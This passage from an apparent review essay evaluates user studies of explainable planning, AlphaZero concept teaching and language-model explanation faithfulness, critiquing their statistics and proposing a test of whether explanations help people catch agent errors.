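The points lost by asking for an explanation can't account for the questions people didn't ask. A guess that is right with probability p earns 50p − 20(1 − p) = 70p − 20 points on average, while a right answer after one explanation earns 45. If the explanation makes the right answer clear, asking earns more on average unless the person is already more than 93 per cent sure. Sreedharan and colleagues suspect that people often failed to work out the best route on their own map. Some may also have noticed the better route and assumed that the robot knew something they didn't, although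 requests for explanations did not clearly decline as the game went on.

An explanation given on request reaches only the people who notice something odd. The dispatcher who believes the bridge takes 9 minutes but never adds up the times for the two routes won't ask why the van took the ring road, so will keep that belief.

Most participants found the explanations helpful, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. More trust was reasonable because the robot never made a mistake, but a robot with a faulty map could offer equally neat corrections. The analysis also covers only the people who asked, and no group went without explanations, so the study doesn't measure how much the corrections improved people's answers.

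### Satisfied users and better plans

Krarup and colleagues measured only satisfaction in their second study. Twenty volunteers imagined working in the warehouse where Tom and Jerry move pallets, and questioned the software until they felt they understood the plan. Ten saw each hypothetical plan beside the original, with the differences shown in colour and the costs highlighted. The other ten saw both plans without highlighting. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without.

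Both groups received a contrastive explanation, so the study tested the effect of highlighting, not the value of seeing a hypothetical plan. The difference between the groups is also less certain than it looks, because the test seems to have treated every questionnaire answer as independent, although one person's answers tend to be similar. The paper reports t = 5.57 and a p-value of about one in ten million. With that t value, the p-value fits a test on roughly 160 separate answers and is far too small for a test on 20 people. People who saw the highlighting asked more questions on average (5.1 compared with 3.7), but the study didn't test what either group had learned.

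In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested whether explanations lead to better plans. They gave people tasks with more goals than any plan could achieve. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points. Participants chose which goals to insist on, received a plan, and tried again for up to 30 minutes. Half of them could also ask why the plan missed a goal, and the software listed the goals they would have to give up to achieve it. Each task had 100 participants, and a higher score earned a bonus of up to £2.50. The last two columns give p-values for the difference in average score.

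| Task | Conflicts between goals | After 9 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent's afternoon | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Delivering packages by truck | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Collecting data with a Mars rover | 102 | 0.16 | 0.88 |

The group with explanations had the higher average in all three tasks. Its lead was statistically significant throughout the family task and from 15 minutes onwards in the truck task. In the rover task it progressed faster at first, but the others caught up. Many participants did more than one task. Among those who already knew the software, explanations seemed to help more with the rover task, though the effect was still not statistically significant.

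People rated the explanations at about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in every task, so the ratings alone did not show that the rover task was different.

These are the best results for explainable planning among the studies here, because they compare people with and without explanations on something other than opinion. However, Eifler and colleagues excluded people who could ask questions but never did, which probably makes the explanations look more helpful than they were. The other group could not ask questions, so nobody in it could be excluded for the same reason. If people who ignore a tool also tend to make less effort, the exclusion removed weak performers from only one group. The paper reports a dropout rate of 25 per cent among first-time users, which is large enough to matter.

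The points stood in for preferences that a real user would have to discover along the way. Because the points were known, ordinary planning software could have found the best combination by itself. Still, the explanations helped people with a real difficulty, seeing how the goals fitted together. When people who had received no explanations were asked what kind they would like, 16 per cent suggested this kind. Another 14 per cent wanted to know about the task itself, such as whether a child could leave a guitar at the music lesson. Correcting the user's model of the task could answer that question, whereas explaining conflicts between goals would not.

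*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* compared two ways of asking about the same goal conflicts. Its 131 participants planned a family afternoon with 19 possible goals. Sixty-five chose from a fixed list of questions and received template answers, while 66 talked to a language model that passed their questions to the planning software. Out of a possible 27 points, the conversational group averaged 20.8 and the template group 20.5, which is not a significant difference. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations, the results are consistent with a true difference anywhere from 1.2 points in favour of the templates to 1.8 in favour of conversation. But people rated the conversational version significantly more helpful, both for improving their plans and for making the task easier.

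In the conversational group, people who asked more questions scored higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such pattern. The paper suggests that people benefit more from conversation when they engage with it. But participants chose how much to ask, so the correlation could also arise because more capable or motivated people asked more questions.

A pilot study had found that people without expertise struggled to think of questions, so the researchers had a language model suggest some. These suggestions made up 62 per cent of the questions the conversational group asked. Suggesting questions may partly remedy the silence in the robot study, if the software can do so for someone who hasn't noticed that anything is wrong.

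### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Can people also learn something useful from the inside of a network? Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human chess players don't yet have, and tried to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters. Their method uses both the search tree and the network:

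1. Take a chess position and the tree from AlphaZero's search. Choose the line of play that the program prefers and a clearly worse line from the same tree.
2. Record the network's activations after each move t of both lines. Call them zₜ⁺ for the better line and zₜ⁻ for the worse one.
3. Look for a vector v such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t, and make the sum of the absolute values of its entries as small as possible, so that most entries are zero. (The vector v = 0 also satisfies this condition as printed, so the actual calculation has to exclude it.)
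4. Find other positions whose best lines satisfy the same condition. These serve as examples of the idea.
5. Keep v only if another program gets better at such positions by studying the examples, and if v carries information that appears in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

The worse line is the foil. If v captures an idea, it offers an explanation of why AlphaZero chose one line over the other. For ideas that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality in step 3. To reduce noise, they also added worse lines that branch off later in the game.

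In one example, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep White's advantage.

The grandmasters first tried to solve positions of this kind, then studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and then tried more positions. They seem to have found AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching and, judging by their comments, understood its plans. In terms of the four outcomes, they got better at predicting the program. Since AlphaZero plays better than any human, copying it in such positions probably improves their chess too.

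With four players and no control group, it is hard to say what caused the improvement. The players may have benefited from practice, the later positions may have been easier, or any collection of surprising AlphaZero moves might have taught them as much. Schut and colleagues checked this last possibility for their machine student, which did not improve with examples chosen by a random vector. A similar comparison with people would need far more players of this strength than are likely to volunteer, though weaker players could take part in a version with easier ideas.

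The researchers used the network's activations to choose good examples and left the grandmasters to work out what the examples had in common. The grandmasters never saw v, and nobody told them the idea in words, because such ideas are hard to name without oversimplifying. The researchers' closest description of the idea behind the queen move is "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". A grandmaster can find the shared idea in a set of chess positions, but a dispatcher may not be able to do the same with delivery routes.

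Learning to agree with a program is useful only where the program is right. If the network that picks the van's route had learned the drivers' preference for a certain petrol station, the same method could teach dispatchers to prefer it too.

### Predicting a language model on new inputs

A language model's explanation of its own answer ought to help people predict its answers to similar inputs. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that dolphins can swim, and its explanation is that all aquatic animals can swim, a reader will expect it to answer that starfish can swim too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

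Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended this test from yes-or-no questions to longer texts. They had GPT-4 Turbo, now well behind newer models, summarise news articles and give medical suggestions, with an explanation each time. Software split the explanations into single points, such as "include the key event", and wrote new inputs to which those points should apply. People then checked which points the model had followed in its new outputs. Precision is the share of points that appeared in the new output. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between the new inputs, so it is high when an explanation covers very different cases.

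| Task | When the model explained itself | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before answering | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After answering | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Before answering | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | After answering | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The explanations of the summaries look good, but their precision needs to be compared with what people would have predicted without them. Nearly everyone expects a news summary to include the key event, so that prediction can be right every time even if the explanation added nothing. The annotators also didn't make their own predictions. They checked points that a reader was supposed to infer, so the study measured how consistently the model followed its explanations. That consistency limits how well anyone could use the explanations to predict the model.

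The medical result is more worrying, because a patient who relied on these explanations would be wrong about much of the advice. Part of the gap may come from the method, since the software split only 57 per cent of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96 per cent of the others. When Limpijankit and colleagues gave the model its original explanation before it answered the new question, precision rose to 1. They conclude that the model normally departs from its explanations. This check shows that the model can follow them, but it doesn't rule out the software's errors as a cause of the gap, because a model that repeats everything in front of it would also repeat misclassified points.

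Some departures may be medically appropriate. Two patients with the same blocked nose may need different advice if one of them has another illness. An explanation that mentions only the nose is too narrow to predict the second answer, whether or not it was a faithful account of the first. Similarly, "the ring road is quicker" doesn't help predict what the van's agent will do with a cylinder on board.

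### Catching the agent's mistakes

None of these studies measured whether explanations help people detect an agent's errors. The planning studies had no errors to find, because the researchers had written the task models and participants learned the tasks from the researchers' descriptions. In the conversational study, participants saw only which goals each plan achieved, not the plans themselves.

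To catch a mistake in a task model, a person has to know something that the model lacks. For example, a dispatcher might know that vans with oxygen cylinders may not use the tunnel. People who learned everything about the task from the experimenter have no such knowledge. The planning results may therefore apply to a family choosing between activities, where the software's information is reliable, but they are little evidence about an agent whose task model came from a language model and omits a rule.

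The studies also don't fairly compare the two approaches, because none of them gave people both kinds of explanation for the same agent's decision. The switch game comes closest. In it, players who learned the missing precondition finished sooner than players who saw a saliency map. But those explanations weren't about an agent's decision, and a saliency map shows less than researchers can now find inside a network.

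Internal methods may be more useful for deciding which runs a person should examine. Naagarajan and Streif's score for unusual activations separated failed runs from successful ones somewhat better than a simple count of steps did. A warning based on such a score could alert people who wouldn't have thought to ask a question. But the warning wouldn't show what is wrong, and Naagarajan and Streif didn't test whether people who received it found more errors.

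A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could show experienced dispatchers a series of van plans, some based on a task model with a rule missing, and count both the bad plans they catch and the good plans they reject. The second count matters because someone who rejects everything will catch every bad plan. Different groups could receive no explanation, a comparison with the bridge, the conditions the planner checked for each road, or the agent's trace.

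The comparison would probably be a poor explanation here, because "The bridge takes three minutes longer" doesn't mention the tunnel and makes the ring road look like a considered choice. Listing the conditions might work better. If the software reports that the ring road requires only a van at the depot, a dispatcher who knows about the cylinder rule can notice the missing condition and add it.
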